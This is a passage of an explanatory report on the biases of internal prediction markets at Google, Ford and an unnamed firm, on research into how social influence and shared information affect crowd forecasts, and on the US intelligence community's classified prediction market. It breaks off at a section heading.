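The contrast between completion and quality is less certain. In 2008 the researchers had divided Google's internal questions differently, into "performance", which covered schedules and quality, and "company news", such as whether an office would open in Russia. Both groups were significantly biased, by 21 and 18 points respectively. Together they contain 60 questions and 17,487 trades, the same totals as completion and quality in 2013, so the researchers seem to have re-sorted the same questions. The gap between the 2013 coefficients for completion and quality could also be due to chance, since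 it is about 15 points with a standard error of about 11. The gap between completion and demand is probably real, at 20 points with a standard error of about 8.

The prices in Google's markets were most often too optimistic on questions about project completion. A question about whether an AI developer's safety evaluation will finish before the planned release date is of the same type.

### Who made the optimistic bets

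Every trade in Google's prediction markets had a buyer and a seller, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz could compare the two traders. They counted a trader as optimistic if she bought an outcome that was good for Google or sold one that was bad for it, and looked for what the optimists had in common. Google supplied data on who worked on which project, and an internal survey had asked employees to name their friends.

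New hires tended to trade optimistically, and the more recently they had joined, the stronger the tendency. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that these employees, most of whom had come straight from university, had not yet learned how far Google's deadlines and demand figures were goals rather than forecasts. The tendency was strongest on questions about deadlines and demand. New hires seem to have brought into the market the same confusion between targets and forecasts that was present in the official forecasts.

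*Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* (2015), a summary of the published article, also attributes the bias to people who were too optimistic about their own and their friends' projects. The 2013 draft has stronger evidence of this bias among friends of a project's members than among the members. On a scale from −1 to +1, friends leaned 0.14 further towards optimism than other traders, with a standard error of 0.07. Members leaned 0.13 further, but with a standard error of 0.10, so that result could be chance.

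The draft is also inconsistent about whether project members and their friends lost on their trades. In the introduction, their trades are neither profitable nor unprofitable overall, but in a later passage they earn lower returns. The estimates support the introduction, since both groups' returns were only slightly below other traders' and the differences could easily be luck. Project members who bet optimistically in a market that was already too optimistic should have lost, so perhaps they also knew things about their projects that offset their optimism, but the estimates are too rough to tell.

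The people on the other side of these trades were software engineers with longer service at the Mountain View headquarters, whom Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe as central to Google's networks. As a group they were less optimistic and made more money. The clearest pessimists were traders who had earned high returns in the past. Experience by itself mattered less than the abstracts suggest. People who had made many trades did bet against some of the market's other errors, such as the overpricing of favourites, but in both drafts their tendency to bet against optimism is small and statistically insignificant.

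Project members and their friends together made only about 10% of the trades, so they could not have kept prices high for long without help. At 46%, a contract on something with a 20% chance of happening offers an easy profit to anyone willing to sell it. Either too few of the other traders recognised the opportunity, or those who did ran out of Goobles. (Colleagues who sat close together also tended to trade alike, so the number of independent opinions was smaller than the number of traders.)

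### The morning after a good day for the shares

Traders' optimism rose and fell with Google's share price. After a day on which the shares gained 2%, an ordinary good day at the time, traders overpriced the good answers by a further 3 to 4 points. The average bias over all questions was about 10 points, so one such day could increase it by about a third. The effect was gone a day later.

Real good news about Google's products could raise both the share price and the forecasts, but it would not explain the fall in returns to expiry. If the news had justified the higher contract prices, the contracts would have paid off more often and returns would not have fallen. The effect also remained when the researchers allowed for the day of the week and movements in the wider stock market. It was weaker in the 2008 draft's estimates that gave large trades more weight than small ones, so it may have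 come mainly from people making small bets.

In a later paper, *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found similar swings across much of working life at Google. On days when the shares rose, employees reported more satisfaction with their jobs, worked slightly shorter hours and held more optimistically biased beliefs about the company's performance. The effects lasted one or two working days and were stronger among people with larger grants of shares and options. On those same days, however, employees judged job candidates and colleagues' ideas more harshly. These effects appeared even though Google's leaders told staff to ignore the share price and the company reportedly fined people caught checking it the price of one share.

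### Did the bias disappear?

Cowgill and Zitzewitz concluded in their 2013 draft that the optimism bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the period. They fitted a linear time trend, in which the good answers were overpriced by 21 points in April 2005, correctly priced by early 2007 and underpriced by about 8 points by September 2007.

In the 2008 draft, the bias was 21 points in 2005, 3 points in 2006 and 9 points in 2007. The 2007 figure has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so it is compatible with no bias and with one as large as in 2005. Optimism clearly fell after the first year, but it is uncertain whether it then disappeared or partly came back, because traders made fewer than 5,000 of the relevant trades in 2007.

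Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the improvement to learning and selection. Only 36% of the people who traded in one quarter traded again in the next, and those who had done well were more likely to return, so the market gradually lost its worst forecasters. Over the same period, Google grew from 5,680 employees at the end of 2005 to 10,674 a year later, and newcomers tended to be optimistic. If the market improved anyway, the selection must have been fairly powerful. But the same decline would also appear if Google had begun to finish more of its projects on time, or if the organisers had asked fewer questions about deadlines. Neither draft distinguishes between these explanations.

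Marking down a biased forecast works only while the bias stays roughly the same, and Google's changed too quickly for that. After 2005, a manager would sensibly have taken about 20 points off the price of every good answer. In 2006, that correction would have made almost unbiased forecasts far too pessimistic.

The drafts seem to disagree about when in a market's life the optimism was greatest. In 2008, Cowgill and colleagues reported more optimism early in each quarter, with 12 points in the first month and 7 in the third. In 2013, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found almost no optimism in the first five trades of each contract, but 16 points between the 101st and the 200th. The first result measures optimism by date and the second by number of trades. The difference between the months is also small enough to be chance, and only 46 questions attracted more than 100 trades in a contract. Those were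 presumably the questions employees cared about most, so busy markets may have been more biased than quiet ones. Heavy trading therefore won't necessarily make a company's forecasts of its own deadlines more trustworthy.

### Was Google simply unlucky?

A forecaster who gives each of ten projects an even chance and sees two succeed may have been unlucky rather than too optimistic. Cowgill and colleagues considered this explanation and argued against it, noting that Google's shares more than tripled over the period, so events were going better for the company than investors had expected. Most of the rise came in 2005, when the apparent bias was largest.

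This is only a partial answer. Google's share price depended mostly on its advertising business, and the company ran no markets on advertising revenue because the forecasts could have become inside information. Advertising could have boomed while software projects ran late, and one might have caused the other.

Two other findings are stronger evidence that the bias was not just bad luck. The bias remains statistically significant in the 2013 draft, whose standard errors allow for bad luck that hits many projects in the same month. Bad luck with projects also cannot explain why employees overpaid by more on the day after Google's shares had risen. Luck may still account for some of the gap between 46% and 20%, which is based on about 50 questions, but probably not most of it.

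### Ford's car features and Firm X

Ford's employees were also too hopeful about their own company's ideas. Besides its sales markets, which had at most a mild optimistic bias, Ford ran markets on whether possible car features would appeal to customers. Each contract paid out if a feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, reached a set level of interest in a focus group at a stated price. Cowgill and Zitzewitz analysed 48 features and nearly 6,000 trades from the first 15 days.

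Ford's markets on product features were the worst-calibrated in the study. The regression implies that a feature priced at 50% passed the test only about 26% of the time. Features with mixed support among employees seem never to have passed, whereas the prices of the most popular ones were about right. Ford later announced that it had decided against the vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bike carrier because of trading in these markets. That was reasonable, because a low price is a strong warning when prices are generally too high.

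The bias at Ford is harder to interpret than Google's. Optimists there always bought and pessimists always sold, so a dislike of selling would look like optimism. Every contract also started at 50%, which was far too high for most features. Cowgill and Zitzewitz checked whether prices were just stuck near that starting point, but the pattern was much the same after 100 trades as after 25. They could not find out whether Ford's employees would have learned, because the company changed the rules after two weeks. Contracts then paid according to the final market price instead of the focus group's answer, so traders had to guess what other traders would think.

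Firm X, by contrast, had almost no bias. Its coefficient on optimism is +0.021 with a standard error of 0.021, which is precise enough to rule out a bias like Google's. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz divided the questions into ten topics, they found a few biases in different directions. Traders expected too much inflation, which would have been good for the company, but also too much unemployment. The number of biases was only slightly more than chance would produce in so many comparisons.

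The manager who started Firm X's markets wanted to teach colleagues to think in probabilities. The company picked 58 people with relevant expertise, and the 57 who took part averaged 220 trades each over nearly five years, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford. It paid no prizes but publicised the best traders. Firm X's traders were not optimistic, but they were forecasting outside events, and Google's ordinary volunteers were not optimistic about those either. The choice of questions, rather than careful selection or long practice, may therefore explain most of the difference in optimism between the two companies. If so, hand-picked experts could be just as wrong about their own company's deadlines.

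### Did they believe it?

Cowgill and Zitzewitz saw signs of strategic optimism at Google. The bias was largest on outcomes employees could control, as one would expect if teams were betting on their own deadlines to impress management. Such bets also risked little, since the most a trader could lose in a quarter was her chance in a raffle, worth perhaps $100. A manager's good opinion of the project could easily be worth more.

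But sincere optimism would produce the same pattern. People planning work tend to think through its steps and forget how often similar work has run late. *Prediction markets* lists this "inside view" among the possible causes. It applies to deadlines much more than to the price of oil, and it would affect a team's friends as well as the team.

The other evidence mostly suggests that the optimism was sincere. Employees trying to impress their managers had no reason to try harder the day after the shares rose. New hires had no obvious reason to flatter more than their colleagues, unless they felt less secure in their jobs. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that the bias shrank between 2005 and 2007, although the strategic motives did not obviously go away. They concluded that strategy, overconfidence, mood and inexperience all contributed, but did not estimate how much each did.

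Most of the bias was probably sincere, judging roughly by who made the trades. People with no recorded tie to the project made about 90% of them, and most of these people had little to gain from making the project look on time. They could have profited by selling to the optimists until the price fell to 20%, but it stayed at 46%. Hiding the traders' names would therefore probably have left most of the bias in the price.

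## When do many insiders make the same mistake?

Many insiders make the same mistake when the same evidence, leaders and hopes influence all their forecasts. Averaging the forecasts, or letting people trade on them, cancels errors that differ from person to person but not those that people share.

Suppose a project will take 20 weeks. Three employees guess 12, 24 and 26 weeks. They are wrong by 8, 4 and 6 weeks, but their average of 20.7 is less than a week off. Three of their colleagues guess 12, 14 and 16 weeks. Their errors are the same size, but all three guesses are too low, so their average of 14 weeks is six weeks too short.

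Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, give the general rule, known as the diversity prediction theorem. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the guesses. Both groups here have an average individual squared error of 38.7. Subtracting the first group's variance of 38.2 removes nearly all of that error, but the second group's variance is only 2.7. By this measure, a group's average is never less accurate than its members are on average, but it is hardly more accurate when they all err in the same direction.

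### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose that n employees each state the probability that a project will finish on time. A person's error is the gap between her figure and the one that somebody with all the evidence would give. If each person's error has variance $s^2$, and any two people's errors have correlation $r$, the variance of the average adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divides by $n^2$:

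$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[\frac{1-r}{n} + r\right]$$

The first term in the brackets shrinks as more people join, and the second stays where it is. With a typical individual error of 20 points ($s = 20$), the average behaves like this:

| Forecasters | Typical error if r = 0 | Typical error if r = 0.3 | Independent forecasters they are worth at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 points | 20.0 points | 1 |
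| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 11.0 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred people are worth about three independent ones, and recruiting another nine hundred changes almost nothing. (The 0.3 is only an illustration, but it isn't an extreme figure for people who work in the same building on the same product.)

The formula also assumes that the errors average out to zero over many questions. If everyone leans towards good news, the group's average keeps that shared bias in full, however many people take part. With a bias of 20 points, the average of a hundred otherwise independent forecasts would have a typical error of 20.1 points, or 22.9 points at a correlation of 0.3. Management can subtract a steady bias, but no fixed correction removes correlated errors, because they are too high on some questions and too low on others.

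### How a company gives its staff the same errors

Some of the shared error comes from who joins the company. Cowgill and colleagues cite the economists De Meza and Southey's argument that the people who start firms are the ones most over-optimistic about their prospects. Cowgill and colleagues add that optimistic employees may be cheaper to pay in stock options. Someone who expects the company to do well values its options more, so she is more likely to take the job than an equally able sceptic. A company that pays in options may therefore recruit optimists unintentionally.

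Once hired, employees read the same documents. If a weekly status report counts finished tasks and leaves out the hard ones, its readers will all overestimate progress. Employees also listen to the same leaders and talk to each other. Sunstein, in *Group Judgments*, gives two reasons why deliberating groups often fail. Some members withhold what they know because of the information in other members' statements, and some silence themselves because of social pressure. An employee who doubts a launch date hears three confident colleagues, assumes they know something she doesn't, and keeps quiet.

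Cowgill and colleagues used Google's prediction markets to measure how far opinions spread among employees. They knew where each trader sat and which contracts each trader already held. For every trade, they tested whether the buyer sat closer than the seller to people who already held the contract.

Employees who sat close together tended to trade alike. An employee was 12 to 20% more likely to be the buyer in a trade on an outcome if a colleague ten feet away had bet on it. The correlation weakened with distance across a floor, and people on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than people in different cities. A five-foot partition between two desks made no difference. Employees who shared a manager three levels below a senior vice-president also traded alike, as did those who went to each other for advice, but friendship was not a strong predictor of similar trades.

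To check whether like-minded people had simply sat together, Cowgill and colleagues used Google's practice of moving its American employees to new desks about every 90 days. They compared each trader's positions with those of her current neighbours and of her neighbours three months earlier and three months later. If Google had been seating like-minded people together, future neighbours would already have traded alike. They hardly did, but traders' positions did resemble those of their current and past neighbours. Sitting together therefore seems to have changed how people traded.

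The study measured whether neighbours agreed, not whether they were wrong. Good information also spreads between desks, and neighbours may have heard the same announcement rather than persuaded each other. Either way, their bets were no longer independent evidence, and making the bets anonymous would not have changed that.

### Does talking make a group less accurate?

Experiments have given mixed results on whether people forecast worse after learning what others think. National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes an informal test in which 82 visitors to a university open day guessed how many sweets were in a jar. Their median guess was 751, and the true number was 752. Other groups, who had heard an earlier guess or the average of earlier guesses, gave medians between 882 and 1,109.

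Lorenz and colleagues ran a more careful version in Zurich with 144 students, twelve to a session. Each student answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. For two questions, they learned nothing about the others' answers. For another two, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the last two they saw everybody's estimates. They earned money for accurate estimates and nothing for agreeing.

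When the students saw each other's answers, their estimates converged strongly, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, so a manager who looked at that range would have been more likely to miss it. The students became more confident than they were when they answered alone.

The word "undermine" in the study's title is a little strong, because the average didn't get worse. The main harm was that the amount of disagreement became less informative. Nearly identical answers from twelve people are good evidence if they answered separately, but much weaker evidence if they had seen each other's answers, and an outsider can't tell the two cases apart from the answers alone.

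*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a larger experiment with more favourable results, which Becker published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. Its 1,360 participants estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal, and each gave three estimates. In thirteen networks of 40 people, everyone had the same number of connections and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. In another thirteen networks of 40, many people were connected to one central person. The remaining 320 participants revised their answers without any information about other people's.

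In the equal networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but the typical individual's error also fell by 23% and the error of the group's average by 10%. The average improved because people who started out more accurate changed their answers less, and so pulled the others towards them. There was no such improvement in the group average when people revised alone.

In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central person, an ordinary participant chosen at random who had no authority. When that person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's average fell by 43%, and when it pulled the other way, the error rose by 19%. The gap between the central person's first answer and the group's first average had a correlation of 0.92 with how the group later moved.

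Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement. That may be right, but his own second experiment, on financial forecasts, did not reproduce it either. Individuals became more accurate, but the group's average hardly changed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of social influence depends on both how centralised the network is and what people believed at the start, so neither alone is enough to predict the result.

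Companies have unusually central people, and their employees may start with a shared bias. The shared bias looks particularly harmful. In the experiments in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), a group's shared bias at the start was the clearest predictor of how badly its members did, even after allowing for each person's own bias and confidence. A larger shared bias also made people give more weight to their peers, so the groups that most needed an outside opinion relied more heavily on their own members.

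Becker's favourable mechanism may also fail in a company. It depends on the best-informed people being the least swayed by others, but the least swayed person is often the one who promised the launch date. The same objection applies to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, which proposes using people's resistance to influence to improve the group's estimate.

Groups that discuss their reasons have a better record than groups that only exchange numbers. WPSU (2018), a public broadcaster, reported on experiments by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues in which small groups talked through general-knowledge questions and reduced their errors. Most groups said that they had shared arguments and reasoned together. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a follow-up with 500 people in chatroom groups of four, and two further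 studies. It attributes the advantage to groups that break a question into parts and estimate them together. A company could sensibly collect private forecasts, let people argue in small groups, and then collect forecasts again, although each group can only combine what its members know.

### Can a few well-informed traders correct the price?

Supporters of prediction markets reasonably reply that a few well-informed people can correct a biased crowd by betting against it. Economists call these well-informed people marginal traders because the price depends on whoever is still willing to trade at the margin.

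How far a few well-informed employees can move a price depends on how much they can bet. Suppose that 95 employees put a project's chance of success at 50%, while five who have seen the test results put it at 20%. Everyone has 1,000 points. If they all bet to maximize the long-run growth of their points, the price settles at the average belief weighted by points, which is 48.5%. To bring it down to 25%, the five would need five-sixths of all the points, so each would need 95 times as many as each of their colleagues.

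They could win those points over time. If 20% is the correct probability, each settled question of this kind multiplies their holdings, relative to everyone else's, by about 1.2 on average. It would take about 24 such questions, settled one after another, to bring the price down to 25%. At Google the process had to start again every quarter, when all traders received equal new budgets of play money. Equal budgets are fair and stop one rich trader from dominating the forecasts, but they also prevent good forecasters from gaining influence.

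Cowgill and colleagues found 1,747 moments in Google's markets when the highest bids on all the possible answers to one question added up to more than one Gooble. Anyone could then buy a full set of contracts for one Gooble and sell them separately at a guaranteed profit. Traders typically removed these opportunities in about two minutes, and the trading program that took part in about half of all trades made many of its trades this way. Traders needed only arithmetic to take this profit, not an opinion about any project. The overpricing of good news, by contrast, lasted for months.

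In a public market, an outsider with a better forecast can also help correct the price by trading with her own money. The traders who set the price in an internal market must come from the same workforce, and they have the same documents and often the same share options.

Adding even one outsider can improve a forecast. The average forecast of the hundred insiders has a typical error of 11.1 points. Suppose an outsider joins them whose typical error is 20 points, the same as each insider's, but unrelated to theirs. Giving her forecast about a quarter of the weight reduces the combined error to 9.7 points, which is lower than any number of extra insiders could achieve. A real outsider would share some sources with the insiders, so the gain would be smaller. She may also know less about the project.

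### Counting the status report only once

Researchers at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories looked for a way to correct for shared information without bringing in outsiders. They started from *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (Chen, Fine and Huberman, 2001), which combined people's stated probabilities by multiplying them. Multiplication is correct when everyone has separate evidence, but it counts shared evidence once for each person who has seen it.

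A made-up case shows how serious this can be. Five engineers start with even odds that a project will finish on time. All five read a status report that raises the odds to 3 to 1. Three of them also have separate bad news from their own parts of the project, and each piece of news halves the odds. These three therefore state odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and the other two state 3 to 1, or 75%. The average of the five forecasts is 66%. Multiplying all five odds together gives about 30 to 1, or 97%.

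Both answers are badly wrong, because the report should count once and each piece of bad news should also count once. The correction has three steps:

1. Ask each person for her own forecast and, separately, for the forecast that follows from what everybody knows. Here the second answer is 3 to 1.
2. Divide the first odds by the second. This leaves 0.5 for each of the three worried engineers and 1 for the other two. Multiplied together, they give 1 to 8.
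3. Multiply by the shared odds once. This gives 3 to 8, or 27%.

All five engineers thought the project would probably finish on time, but based on their combined evidence, it probably won't. No average of their forecasts could have shown this, because the lowest was 60%.

In *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002) used a game called "What Do We All Know?" to make people answer the second question honestly. Each participant spread 100 tickets over the possible outcomes and was paired with the person whose spread was most like hers. The closer the match, the more she earned. Two people who cannot talk will match best by basing their spreads on the evidence they have both seen. They could also match by spreading their tickets evenly, so the researchers made informative matches pay more.

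They tested the method on Stanford students in five sessions of nine to eleven people. The students saw balls drawn from an urn, some privately and some together, and had to judge which of ten outcomes was true. In the table, 0% means a method recovered everything the group had seen, 100% means it did no better than knowing nothing, and higher figures mean it did worse.

| Shared information | Market | Best individual | Multiplying without correction | Multiplying with correction |
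|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two draws, seen by all | 64% | 70% | 157% | 62% |
| Two draws, seen by all | 69% | 65% | 205% | 56% |
| One draw, seen by all | 81% | 62% | 152% | 43% |
| One draw, seen by half | 53% | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| Two different draws, one seen by each person | 52% | 77% | 58% | 66% |

With private information only, uncorrected multiplication had scored between 14% and 28%. Adding one or two shared draws made it worse than having no information in three sessions. The correction recovered most of the lost accuracy and beat the best individual in every session. It beat the market in four of the five sessions, mostly by modest margins, but in the last session it did worse than uncorrected multiplication. When the researchers used the true shared information instead of the students' reports of it, the scores improved to between 18% and 44%, so the weak point was how accurately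 students reported what everybody knew.

Employees would find that harder than the students did. The method assumes that people can separate their private knowledge from what everyone knows, and that their private knowledge is independent. A student can remember which balls she saw alone, but an engineer who has spent a year on a project can't easily tell how much of her confidence came from the status report, how much from the chief executive and how much from her own tests.

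The correction also cannot reveal bad news that nobody knows. If none of the five engineers had any private doubts, all of them would say 75%. Dividing by the shared odds would leave no private information, and counting the report once would return 75%. The general formula that the researchers tested skips this third step and drops shared information altogether, so it would return even odds. Neither version could detect the error if the status report were completely wrong.

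### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) offer a simpler method for questions with a fixed set of answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many of the others will give it. The organisers then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who say no usually know about Harrisburg and realize that most people don't, so they expect to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

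The reasoning behind this compares two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it weren't. People know these figures but are unsure which world they live in, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, which is below every prediction and so shows that Philadelphia isn't the capital, even though most people said it was.

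Over 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors most on state capitals, by 48%, and by only 14% on general knowledge. In other questions, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, and art professionals judged the prices of artworks. The art professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counted that shared knowledge once for every voter. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method needed about a quarter of the votes, instead of half, to accept the higher price.

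Suppose an AI developer asks 20 employees whether a safety evaluation will finish before the planned release. Fourteen say yes and six say no, but on average they predict that 17 will say yes. The method selects "no" because it received six votes when people expected three. That would be a useful warning if the six had seen a problem that the others had missed. Because the method doesn't depend on knowing the outcome, it also works for questions that may never resolve.

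The surprisingly popular method has a weakness in companies that the Philadelphia example doesn't show. The theory assumes that people know how opinion would divide in each possible world, but employees who rarely hear open disagreement may not know this. If managers keep repeating that the release is on schedule, employees may overestimate how many of their colleagues believe it. "No" would then be surprisingly popular whether or not the evaluation was late.

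Prelec and colleagues themselves state the more basic limit: the best answer based on incomplete or misleading evidence may still be wrong. If nobody at the company has noticed the flaw in the evaluation, 19 of the 20 employees may say yes when they had predicted that 18 would. Yes is then also the surprisingly popular answer, so the method selects the wrong answer that the employees share.

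## Did a prediction market give US intelligence analysts a way to dissent?

The US government's Intelligence Community Prediction Market let analysts disagree with official assessments by trading, but little of that disagreement seems to have reached decision-makers. The market ran on a classified network from 2010 to 2020. One person familiar with it estimated that finished intelligence reports cited its forecasts only 10 to 20 times in that time.

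Intelligence analysts forecast dangers rather than sales, and they often use information that outsiders cannot see. In both respects, they resemble the people who assess risks at an AI developer more than Ford's or Google's employees do.

### A public scandal, then a secret market

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made the first attempt with the Policy Analysis Market, a planned exchange for betting on geopolitical events. Several senators condemned it as a market in assassination and terrorism, according to Surf Wiki's *Policy Analysis Market*. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2003, a day after announcing it (Mandel, 2019, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*).

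The next attempt, in 2010, was much more discreet. The office of the Director of National Intelligence and its research agency, IARPA, opened a market inside the classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives its history. Government employees and contractors at any agency could choose to take part if they had top-secret clearance. They traded with points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. An estimated 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, an average of about 44 each, though a few hundred regulars probably made most of them.

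Whether traders appeared under their own names or under pseudonyms matters a good deal for dissent, but Samotin and colleagues do not record which they used. People on a classified network presumably have to log in as themselves, so the administrators could probably have matched trades to traders even under pseudonyms. If so, a pseudonym would have kept a curious manager from learning which trades were an analyst's, but an investigation could still have identified her.

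### How a price can carry dissent

An important intelligence report is usually a coordinated assessment, whose wording analysts from several agencies have agreed on. An analyst in the group who disagrees can argue for different wording or ask for a written dissent. According to an official cited in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), the National Intelligence Council, which works across the agencies, has a tradition of printing such dissents. But somebody has to write the dissent, defend it and face the consequences, and an analyst outside the group may never get the chance to dissent.

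A prediction market lets an analyst dissent without signing a memo or persuading a committee. Suppose the agencies judge in a coordinated report that a foreign government is "likely" to fall within a year, which under their standards means a chance of 55% to 80%. The market price is 0.70, but an analyst at another agency thinks the chance is only 40%. The market used Hanson's logarithmic rule, so she can trade at once without finding a partner. If the constant $b$ is 100, she buys about 125 contracts on "does not fall" for 56 points, which lowers the price of "falls" to 0.40. She gains 69 points if the government survives and loses her 56 if it doesn't. Everyone who opens the page now sees a 40% chance, which is below the range that "likely" covers.

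Her dissent is visible only until other traders reverse it. If colleagues who trust the report buy the price back up to 0.70, anyone who checks the market the next morning will see no disagreement unless they look through the trade history. The price also doesn't show why people traded. It could have fallen to 0.40 because someone had read a new intercept, or because someone from an unrelated desk was trading to pass the time. One official told Ciocca and colleagues that there was "a fair amount of gaming" in the classified market. Traders can earn points from good timing as well as good judgment, so some price movements had little to do with what anyone believed would happen.

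Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or a related forecasting project, and they report no case in which a decision-maker learned of an analyst's dissent through a market price. One interviewee advised supporters of such systems to collect stories of accurate forecasts that had affected high-level decisions, because a few stories would persuade more analysts than a rigorous study. His advice suggests that such stories were scarce. Even if all 10 to 20 citations had drawn attention to a disagreement, there would have been only one or two a year.

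### Were the prices more accurate than the reports?

A way to dissent is more useful if the dissenters are often right. Stastny and Lehner (2018) ran the main test of this in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports published between October 2012 and May 2014 and turned each into a question for the market.

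The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so Stastny and Lehner recruited five experienced analysts who had not written the reports to turn the words into numbers. For each question, a reader gave a personal probability, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied. The reader then adjusted that estimate for events since publication and gave a new personal probability. Between one and four readers answered each question. Stastny and Lehner compared the implied probabilities with the market price on the same day.

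The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports. Traders could react to news that came out after a report, which may explain part of the difference. When the readers allowed for later events, though, the reports' gap fell only to 0.394. The market's advantage was also largest on questions posted soonest after publication, when traders had the least extra news.

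Stastny and Lehner also grouped the forecasts by probability and counted how many of the events happened.

| Probability given | Reports: questions | Reports: share that happened | Market: questions | Market: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

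The traders disagreed with the reports mainly by giving events lower probabilities. They put 68 of the 99 events in the two lowest groups, where the readers put 48, and their lower forecasts were more accurate. Both sources still gave events much too high a chance. About a quarter of the events that the market put at 60–80% happened. The traders work in the same community as the report writers and read the same cables, and they seem to have corrected only part of the shared error, much as Hewlett-Packard's employees did with sales. If most of the events were unwelcome ones, such as outbreaks of violence, the error was toward pessimism, the opposite of Google's. Stastny and Lehner suspect that these questions were harder than those in earlier studies, where analysts were better calibrated.

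The figures also imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who answered "18%" to every question would have had an average error of 0.30, the same as the market's. Nobody could have known that rate beforehand, and giving every event the same probability would not have singled out the six that the market put above 80%, all of which occurred. But a market with thousands of participants should easily match such a simple forecast, and the reports had a larger average error than either.

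Readers who moved their personal forecasts away from a report's conclusion usually became more accurate, but most of them may have been responding to news rather than dissenting. They improved in 32 of 37 such cases, compared with 72 of the 153 cases in which readers moved towards the report. Stastny and Lehner suggest that readers could use a report's analysis to reject its forecast. News is at least as likely an explanation, because only 9 changes went against what readers thought the report implied in the light of later events.

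### Mandel's objections

Mandel argued that Stastny and Lehner had in effect compared the market with the personal views of five analysts who weren't trading on it, rather than with the intelligence reports. The analysts recorded their own forecasts just before estimating the probabilities that the reports implied, and would have found it hard to set those forecasts aside when a report was vague. In 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more, so there was plenty of room for personal views to influence them. Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between readers' personal forecasts and the probabilities they took from the reports. Across the five readers, the accuracy of the personal forecasts and the accuracy of the interpretations had a correlation of 0.98.

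He also calculated Brier scores, including some comparisons that the original article had left out:

| Source of forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Report, as readers understood it | 0.252 |
| Report, allowing for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Analysts working alone were about as accurate as the market. After reading the reports, they scored somewhat better than the market, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.087).

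The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Well-informed readers and authors should agree fairly often, so a correlation of 0.52 would not be surprising even if the readers had done their job perfectly. The 0.98 comes from only five people, who answered different sets of questions, and a reader who happened to get harder reports would have scored worse on both measures. Mandel's comparison of the market with the readers' own forecasts is more damaging, because it does not depend on anyone's interpretation of a report.

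Even if the market's forecasts had been clearly more accurate than the reports, that would not have shown that trading was the reason. Mandel pointed out that traders chose their own questions, decided when to forecast and learned how each question turned out, while report writers answered policymakers' questions when asked and were under much more pressure to justify themselves. He proposed giving the same questions to traders and to analysts working in the usual way, with some of the analysts stating their forecasts as numbers from the start.

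Lehner and Stastny replied in 2019. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, it was still unclear whether the readers had kept their own views out of their interpretations.

The readers' own forecasts are perhaps the most useful result for anyone who wants to hear dissent. Experienced analysts who wrote down a number privately, without a market or a crowd, were more accurate than the coordinated reports as they understood them. If that holds up, an agency could have gotten much of the market's information by asking a few people separately.

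### Did amateurs beat the analysts by 30%?

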